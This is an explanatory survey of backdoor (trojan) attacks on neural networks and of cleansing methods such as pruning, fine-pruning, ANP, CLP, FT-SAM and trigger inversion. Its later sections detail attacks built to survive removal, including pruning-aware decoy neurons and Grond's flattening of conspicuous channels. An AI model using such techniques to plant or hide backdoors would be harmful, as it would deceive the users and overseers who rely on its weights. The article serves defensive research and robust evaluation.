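# Attacks on trojan removal: how backdoors survive cleansing, and how removal methods should be tested

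## What is a trojan, and how do defenders try to remove one?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor reads signs about as well as any other classifier, but reports a speed limit when it sees a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. For a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of training-data tampering, uses "backdoor" and "trojan" as synonyms.

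The problem exists because few users train a network from start to finish on data they have checked. Training takes a lot of computing power, so companies rent it from cloud services or download finished models from public repositories. Much of the training data comes from web pages that nobody has vetted. A user who suspects that a model has a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Cleansing is any procedure that aims to remove a backdoor from a trained model while keeping its normal abilities. Papers also call it removal, purification or mitigation.

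The first backdoor attacks on modern networks date from 2017 and the first defences from 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences, nearly 60% of them about models that are already trained. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small pictures (handwritten digits in MNIST, animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10). Most of what researchers know about cleansing therefore concerns small image classifiers.

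### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples match the labels. The network learns whatever regularities predict the labels, whether people want them or an attacker put them there.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this with a patch. They copied some of the training images, pasted a small pattern onto each copy, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, the pattern could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. For US traffic signs, it was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They also photographed a stop sign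 near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign.

Poisoned training makes a single network both read signs and change its answer when the sticker is present. An attacker could get the same effect by adding a second network that detects the sticker and overrides the first, but usually can't because the user has specified the network's design. In the traffic-sign models, Gu and his co-authors found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture, and the earliest cleansing method built on this observation.

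A patch is easy to spot if anyone looks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger over the whole image as a faint overlay, in an attack that later papers call Blended. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ is the trigger picture (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise), the poisoned image is

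$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the overlay shows. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 250 becomes 130. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training images, where a person might notice the overlay, and raise it later when using the backdoor. In their face-recognition experiments 115 blended images were enough, in a dataset of around 600,000.

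Both attacks use the same training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}}\;\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $\ell$ the loss, which grows as the network's answer moves away from the label $y$. The set $D_{\text{poison}}$ holds images with the trigger, all labelled with the attacker's target class. Some attacks, known as clean-label attacks, keep every label correct by hiding the trigger in images that already belong to the target class. Without $D_{\text{poison}}$, the objective is the ordinary one for training a classifier. The model that fits the whole training set best therefore classifies normal images well and also has the backdoor. Checking the model on held-out images won't reveal the backdoor, because those images contain no triggers.

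### Measuring a backdoor and its removal

Papers throughout this literature use two numbers. The first, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 images from outside the target class. If the model assigns 980 of them to the target class before cleansing and 20 afterwards, ASR has fallen from 98% to 2%.

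Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. If the same model labelled 9,400 of 10,000 trigger-free images correctly before the repair and 9,200 after it, the repair lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 92%.

Neither number means much alone. A defender could scramble every weight in a ten-class model and bring ASR down to about 10%, the rate of random guessing, but the model would be useless. Even a model with no trojan will misclassify some inputs as the target class, so it is unreasonable to expect an ASR of exactly zero.

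### What attackers control and what defenders have

The attacker in the Blended experiments can only slip some samples into the training set. They don't know the network's design or the rest of the data, and somebody else trains the network. An insider on a company's data-collection team could carry out this attack.

A supply-chain attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. In the BadNets scenario, a user sends her training data and a network design to an outside firm, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if accuracy on her own private test images is high enough. As long as the weights pass that test, the firm can produce them however it likes, for instance by adding poisoned images, changing how the training runs, or setting weights by hand. It can also add terms to the training objective. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*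 (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a term that makes triggered images look like clean ones in the network's internal representation.

An evasion attacker has no part in training and controls only the inputs to a model already in use. This attacker can't plant a backdoor but can look for small changes to an input that fool the model. According to Goldblum and colleagues, an evasion attacker usually works out a change for one specific input, while a single backdoor trigger works on any input. Evasion attackers still matter for cleansing because a repaired model goes back into use, where people can give it any input they choose.

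Researchers differ over which attacker to plan for. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, focus on data poisoning because it requires less of the attacker and so seems more likely in practice. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, argue that weak attackers suit research on attacks, which aims to show that even they can do damage, but that defences should be tested against strong ones. That argument seems right for removal, because someone who only contributes images has to accept whatever weights the victim's training produces, whereas a supply-chain attacker can choose the weights in anticipation of the repair.

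The defender usually has the model's weights and a small set of trusted clean data, often 1% to 5% of the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. This is far too little data to train a good model from scratch, which makes repair attractive. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

### How the cleansing methods work

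Pruning means deleting or silencing neurons. In the version that Liu and colleagues introduced, the defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on the clean images drops below a chosen limit. Ideally, the early deletions remove neurons that neither the normal task nor the backdoor uses, later ones remove the neurons that serve the backdoor, and accuracy drops only after those are gone. This relies on the backdoor using neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Fine-pruning then adds a round of retraining on clean data, for cases where that assumption fails.

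Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, rather than neurons that are inactive on clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down within a small limit, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than clean ones did, and most of their errors went to the attacker's target class even though no image carried a trigger. The likely reason is that a small change is enough to activate a dormant backdoor neuron. ANP therefore gives each neuron a scaling factor between 0 and 1, adjusts the factors so that the network stays accurate on clean images both with and without the worst-case changes, and deletes the neurons whose factors end up near 0. Because ANP learns only one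 factor per neuron, 500 images can be enough for ResNet-18, a standard network with 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights.

It is even possible to prune with no data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some part of the network must be unusually sensitive. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this: it is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Their method, CLP, computes an upper bound on that constant for every channel (a group of neurons that applies one filter across the image), using only the weights. It then removes the outliers in each layer, meaning channels whose score exceeds

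$$\mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the layer's mean and standard deviation and the defender picks $u$. If a layer's scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $u = 3$ removes everything above 1.6. To check the idea they measured how far each channel's output moved when they added a real trigger, and the channels that moved most usually had high scores. A defender couldn't run that check, having no trigger.

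Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, here on the trusted clean data, in the hope that the backdoor fades because nothing reinforces it. But according to Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the model already fits the clean images, so the loss is close to its minimum and training hardly changes the weights. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, address this by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that large steps make the model forget the trigger and small ones preserve its accuracy.

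Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM, which changes the weights that plain fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged. Before each training step, it finds the small weight change that would most hurt performance on clean data, then computes the update from the changed weights. This search allows larger changes to larger weights, so it perturbs neurons with large weights the most. The method therefore relies on backdoor neurons having larger weights than other neurons, which Zhu and colleagues observed in their experiments but which training does not guarantee.

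I-BAU searches in the space of inputs. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, set up a contest between an imaginary attacker and the defender:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part finds one change $\delta$, the same for all $n$ clean images, that causes the most errors. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the change stops causing them. The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so the algorithm accounts for that dependence when it updates them. It doesn't require guessing the target class or the number of triggers, but it does assume that a trigger acts like an addition to the image no larger than $C$. A trigger that slightly bends the image fits this assumption less well than a patch does.

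Feature shift tuning, or FST, came out of a finding about how much poison the attacker uses. Min and colleagues compared models at different poisoning rates and saw that when 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the network represented triggered images quite separately from clean ones, and plain fine-tuning could break the link to the target class. At 1% the two kinds of image lay tangled together inside the network and plain fine-tuning failed. (Sha and colleagues, whose title is so confident about fine-tuning, used a 10% rate throughout.) FST replaces the network's last layer, the one that turns internal features into a class, with random weights. It then retrains the whole network on clean data while minimising

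$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\langle w,\, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is large when the new last layer $w$ points the same way as the old one. Minimizing this extra term pushes the two apart, which forces the features underneath to change too. The size of $w$ stays fixed because otherwise making the weights huge could lower the term without limit.

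In trigger inversion, the defender tries to recover the trigger before removing the trojan. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. Most classes need a patch that covers much of the image, so a class that needs only a tiny patch is probably the target of a trojan. The defender then pastes the recovered patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model to ignore the patch. The search assumes that the trigger is a fixed, fairly small pattern and that the attacker has targeted only a few classes. If the attacker has targeted every class, none of them stands out.

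*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which separates the internal features that the normal task uses from the rest. It then trains a second network to alter images, instead of searching for a small patch. This network learns to keep the normal features the same while changing the others as much as possible. The defender then retrains the model on the altered images with correct labels. This can handle triggers that differ from image to image, provided the two kinds of feature can be separated. No inversion method guarantees that the recovered trigger is the attacker's.

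Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, the defender makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean data. The defender then trains the suspect model itself, as the student, to match the teacher's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that a layer responds to most. If the teacher's maps don't highlight the trigger, this training should make the student stop responding to it. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a later method, ARGD, which also matches how the maps relate to one another. Both methods need a teacher that is cleaner than the student, and because they use fine-tuning to produce it, they inherit the weaknesses of fine-tuning.

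A defender who still has the original training data can search it for poisoned examples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, group training examples by the neuron activity they cause. A genuine stop sign and a stop sign with a sticker may have the same label in the poisoned data but cause different activity, and so fall into different groups. The defender can then apply unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if the flagged examples had never been in the training set. The detector must catch essentially all of the poisoned examples, because a few dozen images can be enough to plant a backdoor. A user who downloaded a finished model generally can't use this method because they don't have the training data.

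### How removal can fail

The simplest way removal can fail is that the backdoor survives. An attacker who controls training can place the backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for clean images, so that pruning them would ruin its performance on those images. Liu and colleagues built such an attack against their own pruning method. The attacker can also look for weights that keep the backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning. Both are adaptive attacks, meaning that they are designed with knowledge of the defence. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers almost never test against such attacks.

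The defender's information may also be wrong, in which case a removal method can work as designed and still repair the wrong thing. For example, the trusted data might contain poisoned examples, the recovered trigger might be a harmless quirk of the network, or the list of bad examples might be incomplete.

Less obviously, a repair could do harm. A supply-chain attacker who expects the user to prune or fine-tune a model can supply one with a backdoor that starts working only after those changes to the weights. A check before the repair would find nothing because the backdoor wouldn't work yet.

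Finally, cleansing may reduce ASR to 2% but leave most of the backdoor in place. The link between trigger and target class is then too weak for the test to detect, so the defender would reasonably conclude that the model is clean. A slightly different trigger or a later round of training may restore the backdoor.

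## How can a backdoor survive pruning?

Pruning was one of the first cleansing methods to work against backdoors. Liu and colleagues introduced it in a 2018 paper, along with an attack that evades it and a modified defence designed to stop that attack.

### Why deleting quiet neurons worked

They first rebuilt three attacks from the year before. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network for spoken digits reported the next digit up (a "3" became a "4") whenever the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misread any sign with a Post-it note on it, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. For the signs, ASR is the proportion of the network's normal accuracy that the trigger removes.

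The face network had more neurons than it needed to recognise faces. In its last convolutional layer (the last one that applies filters across the image), some neurons were inactive on ordinary faces but active on faces with the sunglasses. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the speech network. They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, because deleting neurons there affects the network's behaviour more than deleting them in earlier layers.

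ASR fell sharply once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the task, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender without the trigger can't measure ASR, so she stops pruning when she has lost as much clean accuracy as she will accept. With a limit of 4 percentage points, pruning cut ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech, and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

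### Decoys for the defender

All this depends on where the backdoor is, and an attacker who controls training can move it. In the pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains the network on clean data, prunes it as the defender would, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The dormant neurons are gone, so the backdoor has to go into neurons that clean inputs also use. If the smaller network can't learn both the clean task and the backdoor, the attacker restores a neuron and tries again.

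The user specified the network's design, so the attacker can't return a network with neurons missing. The attacker therefore restores the deleted neurons with their old weights but lowers their biases. A neuron's bias is a constant added to its input, and a low enough bias keeps the neuron inactive on clean inputs. A defender who deletes the least active neurons first will remove these decoys before she reaches the backdoor, and by then she is also deleting neurons the network needs for its normal task. Inspecting the decoys won't help her either, because they have the weights that training without a backdoor would have produced.

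One set of neurons can do both jobs because the neurons in these networks output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged, so a neuron can carry information in how strongly it fires as well as in whether it fires. For example, a neuron might output 2 for an ordinary face and 9 for a face with the sunglasses. A trigger could also work by quieting neurons that are normally active. In the face network that Liu and colleagues targeted with this attack, clean and triggered pictures activated the same neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about 84% of the layer's neurons stayed dormant on both.

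Pruning then failed on all three tasks. On face recognition, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. On speech recognition, the defender could still reduce ASR to 13%, but clean accuracy dropped by 55 points instead of the previous 4. On traffic signs, ASR stayed high however much the defender pruned. The attacker gave up little backdoor strength. Before any pruning, ASR on traffic signs was 90% instead of 99%, and the other two backdoors were about as strong as before.

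### Fine-pruning as a game

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning on clean data should leave a backdoor in dormant neurons untouched, because training changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it. It should disrupt a backdoor in shared neurons, which clean inputs do activate. Fine-pruning combines the two methods to counter both placements, since pruning deletes a backdoor in dormant neurons and fine-tuning disrupts one in shared neurons.

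Liu and colleagues treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR. On speech, for example, fine-tuning against the ordinary attack left clean accuracy at 99.0% and ASR at 43.5%, for a utility of 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555. They published the matrix of utilities for speech. The lower half of this table applies the same subtraction to their traffic-sign results.

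| Task and defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech, fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Traffic signs, fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs, fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

The defender should choose fine-pruning in every case. The attacker wants the lowest number in whichever row the defender picks, and the attack that achieves this depends on the task and the defence. On speech, the pruning-aware attack is better against fine-tuning (0.468), and the ordinary attack is slightly better against fine-pruning (0.968). On traffic signs, the ordinary attack is better against fine-tuning, and the pruning-aware attack is better against fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack, which is true for their traffic-sign results but not for their speech results.

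The gap between 0.968 and 0.986 comes almost entirely from an ASR of 2% in one case and 0% in the other, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The gap is much larger on traffic signs, where fine-tuning scores 0.453 against the more sophisticated attack but below zero against the simple one. Testing with only the sophisticated attack would miss the lower score. An attack designed to beat one defence can be weaker than a simple attack against another, so defences should be tested with both.

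On faces, fine-tuning alone cut ASR to 0% for both attacks. That doesn't fit the dormant-neuron account very well. If the ordinary backdoor had been entirely in neurons that clean faces never activate, fine-tuning should have left it intact. Fine-tuning must have changed some of the weights the backdoor relied on.

In its original tests, fine-pruning reduced ASR to 2% or less on faces and speech, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On traffic signs, ASR remained at 29% for the ordinary attack and 37% for the pruning-aware one. Liu and colleagues point out that the traffic-sign attacker has an easier task, since any wrong answer counts as a success. They also admit that they can't rule out starting weights from which fine-tuning would converge without removing the backdoor. Later attacks try to find such weights by training for flat minima.

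Researchers still use fine-pruning as a baseline. It was the third most popular defence to compare against in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. But when Xu and Koffas ran it on CIFAR-10 in 2025, the BadNets patch kept an ASR of 72% and the Blended overlay kept nearly 100%, even though both attacks are older than fine-pruning. Beating fine-pruning is therefore weak evidence that a new removal method works well.

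### Measuring what the trigger does inside the network

Fine-pruning guesses which neurons carry the backdoor from their activity on clean inputs. A researcher who has the trigger can measure how far it moves each neuron's output, as Zheng and colleagues did to check CLP. They called this measure trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert f_l^{(k)}(x)-f_l^{(k)}(x')\big\rVert_2$$

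where $D$ is a set of clean images, $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_l^{(k)}$ is the channel's output. If a channel outputs a single number, and the trigger moves it from 0.4 to 3.4 on one image and from 1.0 to 2.0 on another, its TAC over the two images is 2.0. Because it requires the trigger, TAC serves as a research tool and as a standard for judging the guesses that real defences make.

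In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas used TAC to examine 512 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-18. Networks with ordinary backdoors had a few neurons with far higher TAC than the rest. For each of ten attacks, deleting every neuron above a suitable cutoff removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Several of these attacks use triggers that people can't see, and others try to make triggered images look like clean ones in the network's internal representation, but their backdoors were still concentrated in a few neurons with high TAC.

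An attack is stealthy in parameter space if the weights contain no such conspicuous group for a defender to find. An invisible trigger does not guarantee this. A slight trigger may even make the backdoor more conspicuous in the weights. Xu and Koffas suggest that when the trigger barely changes the image, the network needs a stronger internal response to change its answer.

### How Grond spreads the backdoor out

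Their own attack, Grond, is a supply-chain attack designed to leave no conspicuous neurons. The first of its two parts is the trigger, a faint pattern that the attacker computes in advance on a separate clean network, called the surrogate. The attacker searches for one small change that pushes images of every kind towards the target class. In the main experiments, the pattern changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Grond is a clean-label attack, so the attacker adds the pattern only to training images of the target class.

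The other part, adversarial backdoor injection, changes how training runs. After each pass through the training data, the attacker scores every channel with the same sensitivity bound that CLP uses, and replaces the weights of the outliers with the layer's average. (Setting them to zero, as a pruning defence does, kept training from converging.) The next pass rebuilds the backdoor, because the poisoned images still train the network to respond to the trigger. The attacker then replaces the weights of any channel that has become too prominent. After many rounds, the backdoor is made of small contributions from neurons all over the network.

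The pruning-aware attack of 2018 did almost the opposite, concentrating the backdoor in the few neurons that the normal task used. Both approaches make it hard to delete the backdoor without harming the normal task. With Grond, the defender would have to remove too many neurons that each contribute a little to the backdoor, and most of them also help to classify clean images.

Xu and Koffas tested Grond and 12 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 against four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods. Each earlier attack fell below 60% ASR, their threshold for defeat, against at least one of the nine methods. Grond, with 5% of the training images poisoned, kept a mean ASR of 91.7% after pruning and 93.4% after fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR in percent for Grond and three of the earlier attacks. Narcissus, the strongest of the earlier attacks on average, also keeps its labels correct and uses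 a trigger that carries features of the target class. RNP is a pruning method that makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover them to expose the backdoor neurons.

| Removal method | BadNets | Blended | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 71.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
| ANP | 1.1 | 0.3 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| CLP | 49.0 | 0.5 | 97.8 | 87.9 |
| RNP | 13.8 | 58.0 | 94.6 | 85.2 |
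| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0 | 99.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 80.1 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 93.9 |
| FST | 13.1 | 100.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 13.1 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

FT-SAM was the strongest defence. It cut the success rate of all 12 earlier attacks to 24% or below. It weakened Grond only slightly, though more than any other method did. By the 2018 measure of utility, a defender using FT-SAM scores about 0.68 against Narcissus and 0.12 against Grond, probably because FT-SAM focuses on large weights. It changed a few neurons drastically in a BadNets model, but in a Grond model the changes were smaller and no small group of neurons stood out.

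The backdoor seems to survive because of the repeated flattening. When Xu and Koffas trained InceptionNeXt, a newer image classifier, with the same trigger but no flattening, FT-SAM cut ASR to 2.4%. With flattening, ASR after FT-SAM was 92%. They also added flattening to earlier attacks and tested the modified attacks against ANP. BadNets, Blended and Narcissus became much harder to remove, while WaNet, which bends the image very slightly, gained little.

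The headline figures overstate Grond's resistance for two reasons. First, the defences mostly ran at their default settings, and FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0%. A defender who suspected this kind of backdoor might fine-tune harder and accept a larger loss of accuracy. Second, Grond's resistance varies with the network. On DenseNet121, another standard image classifier, FT-SAM reduced ASR to 24% or 17%, depending on which network the attacker had used to compute the trigger. On a small InceptionNeXt, ASR after FT-SAM was 90% if the attacker had computed the trigger on the same design, and 2% if the attacker had used ResNet-18.

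Defences worked less well on bigger networks. Transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, don't have the kind of channels that CLP scores, so Xu and Koffas instead scored attention heads, the units that determine which parts of an image to combine. They also allowed a stronger trigger. ASR stayed above 85% in every transformer they tested, whichever of three fine-tuning methods they used.

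### How well hidden is it?

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's internal representation and in its weights. Two of Grond's developers took part in the study. Grond left the smallest trace in the weights, even when the comparison excluded attacks that had largely failed. It did not leave the smallest trace in the image or the internal representation, and no attack left the smallest trace in all three places. Attacks with less visible triggers tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights (a rank correlation of −0.28 within a dataset).

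Flattening every outlier seems to leave a Grond model with more even channel scores than a clean network, which might help a defender. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, the highest CLP score of any channel was 6.09 in a clean ResNet-18 and 3.60 in a Grond model. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the figures were 5.31 and 3.14. CLP flags only scores that are too high, but a defender with a few clean networks of the same design could look for a maximum that is suspiciously low. This sign isn't dependable, since Grond's maximum was slightly above the clean network's on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

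The attack was also less effective away from CIFAR-10, even with no defence. Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10, 76% on Tiny ImageNet, 60% on Imagenette and 59% on CIFAR-100. They warn that a small trace can mean the backdoor never properly formed. Xu and Koffas had better results on their own larger dataset, 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, where Grond's ASR was 94% before any defence and averaged 92% after three defences.

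### Would the trigger fool a clean network?

Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a network give the wrong answer. Such changes often work on networks without a backdoor too, which makes the results above harder to interpret. If the trigger sent half of all images to the target class in a clean network, the ASR would be about 50% even after a perfect removal, and a tester would mistake an ordinary weakness of image classifiers for a surviving backdoor.

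The obvious check is to add the trigger to images and measure how often a network trained without poison assigns them to the target class. Xu and Koffas don't report this. In one experiment they add noise to the weights of a clean network and a Grond network, but they give ASR only for the Grond network. Tajalli and colleagues run triggered images through a clean network to compare how strongly its channels respond, but they don't report how often it gives the target class.

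There is indirect evidence that the backdoor does most of the work on CIFAR-10. AdvDoor, one of the 12 earlier attacks, used the same trigger and target class as Grond in these tests, without the flattening. After FT-SAM its ASR was 1.2%, while the network still classified 92% of clean images correctly. So an accurate ResNet-18 can exist that this trigger almost never fools. (FT-SAM may have made the network less sensitive to small changes in general, in which case an ordinary clean network would do worse.)

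Evidence from adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images so that small changes stop fooling it, supports the same conclusion. When Xu and Koffas applied it to Grond, accuracy on images with individually tailored perturbations rose from 4% to 62%, but ASR fell only from 98% to 90%. If the trigger had worked purely through the network's ordinary sensitivity to small changes, ASR should have fallen much further.

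Results on the larger photographs are harder to interpret. On the 200 ImageNet classes, AdvDoor kept an ASR of 98.9% after FT-SAM and 100% after CLP, slightly more than Grond in both cases. Perhaps the defences failed to remove even an ordinary backdoor there. Xu and Koffas had shortened FT-SAM's training on this dataset because the default settings cut clean accuracy to 46.5%. The trigger may also fool these networks without any backdoor. That looks unlikely on Imagenette, because ASR was only 1.8% when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training images, and a network with so little poison should be close to a clean one. It is still possible for the 200-class results, so we can't yet conclude from them that spreading out the backdoor kept ASR high. Any removal test should include a clean network to check whether the trigger works without a backdoor.

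### What defenders can do about it

Estimating TAC more accurately would help a pruning defence against most attacks, but probably not against Grond. Xu and Koffas gave the defender the real trigger, which no actual defender would have, and let her delete the neurons with the highest TAC. This worked against the ten earlier attacks, but against Grond it lowered clean accuracy along with ASR, because the neurons that responded to the trigger also helped classify clean inputs.

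A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned images instead. Xu and Koffas tried a detection method called CT, which trains a network on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about normal features, so any suspect images it still classifies as labelled are probably poisoned. With 5% of the images poisoned, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images. With 2.5% poisoned, it found 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean images. Grond's trigger resembles normal features of the target class, so the random labels also disrupt what the network learns about the trigger.

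A more promising reply uses TAC to guide retraining. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it from clean data, and only at one place: the input to the network's last layer. Whatever a backdoor does in earlier layers, it has to change this input to change the answer. For each class $k$ they look for the smallest single shift $s$ that would send every clean image to that class:

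$$s_k^*=\arg\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i+s)\ \ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the last layer's input for image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the weights that give class $j$ its score. The constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every image. Suppose there is one rival class, and class $k$ trails it by 2, 5 and 3 points on three images. The shift must make up 5 points to satisfy the constraint on all three. Only the largest gap matters for each rival class, so the problem stays small, with one constraint per rival class however many images the defender has.

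Poisoned training should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so Iwahana and colleagues pick out the class with an abnormally small shift. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the target's shift was 2.35 standard deviations below the average for all classes, and the next smallest was 0.44 below. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give the right answer on clean images both with and without the shift:

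$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(g(\hat{x}_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(g(\hat{x}_i+s_p^*),y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $g$ is the last layer, $p$ is the suspected target class, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the shifted examples get. It resembles retraining on a recovered trigger, except that the defender never has to work out what the trigger looks like in an image.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method left a mean ASR of 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM did slightly better in the same tests, leaving 2.0%. The new method did better on German traffic signs, where it left 2.4% and FT-SAM left 34%, and on ResNet-50, a deeper network, where it left 1.7% and FT-SAM left 6.5%. But it needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With only 1% of the traffic-sign training set, mean clean accuracy dropped from 94% to 70%.

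The six attacks did not include Grond, so it is still unknown whether this method works against it. Working at the last layer should help, because a backdoor spread thinly through earlier layers must still show up there. Finding the target class could be harder. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a similar outlier among patches in the image, flagged only 5 of 20 Grond models in Xu and Koffas's tests. But the method may not depend much on finding the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues instead used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.7%.

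They also used their estimate of TAC for pruning, which gave much worse results. Pruning left a mean ASR of 46% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning afterwards, as fine-pruning prescribes, left 48%. For BadNets, pruning cut ASR to 38%, but fine-tuning on clean data brought it back to 100%.

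## Can a backdoor be trained to survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors, barely affects others, and can restore one that pruning had weakened. An attacker who understands these differences can try to produce weights that fine-tuning won't repair.

### Why fine-tuning removes some backdoors and not others

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a neuron that outputs $\max(0,\, w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the output of the previous layer, the gradient is

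$$\nabla_w \ell=\begin{cases}\delta\,h & \text{if } w\cdot h+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. On clean data this gradient can be near zero because the neuron is inactive, as Liu and colleagues argued for ordinary backdoors, or because the network already fits the clean images, which makes $\delta$ small even for active neurons.

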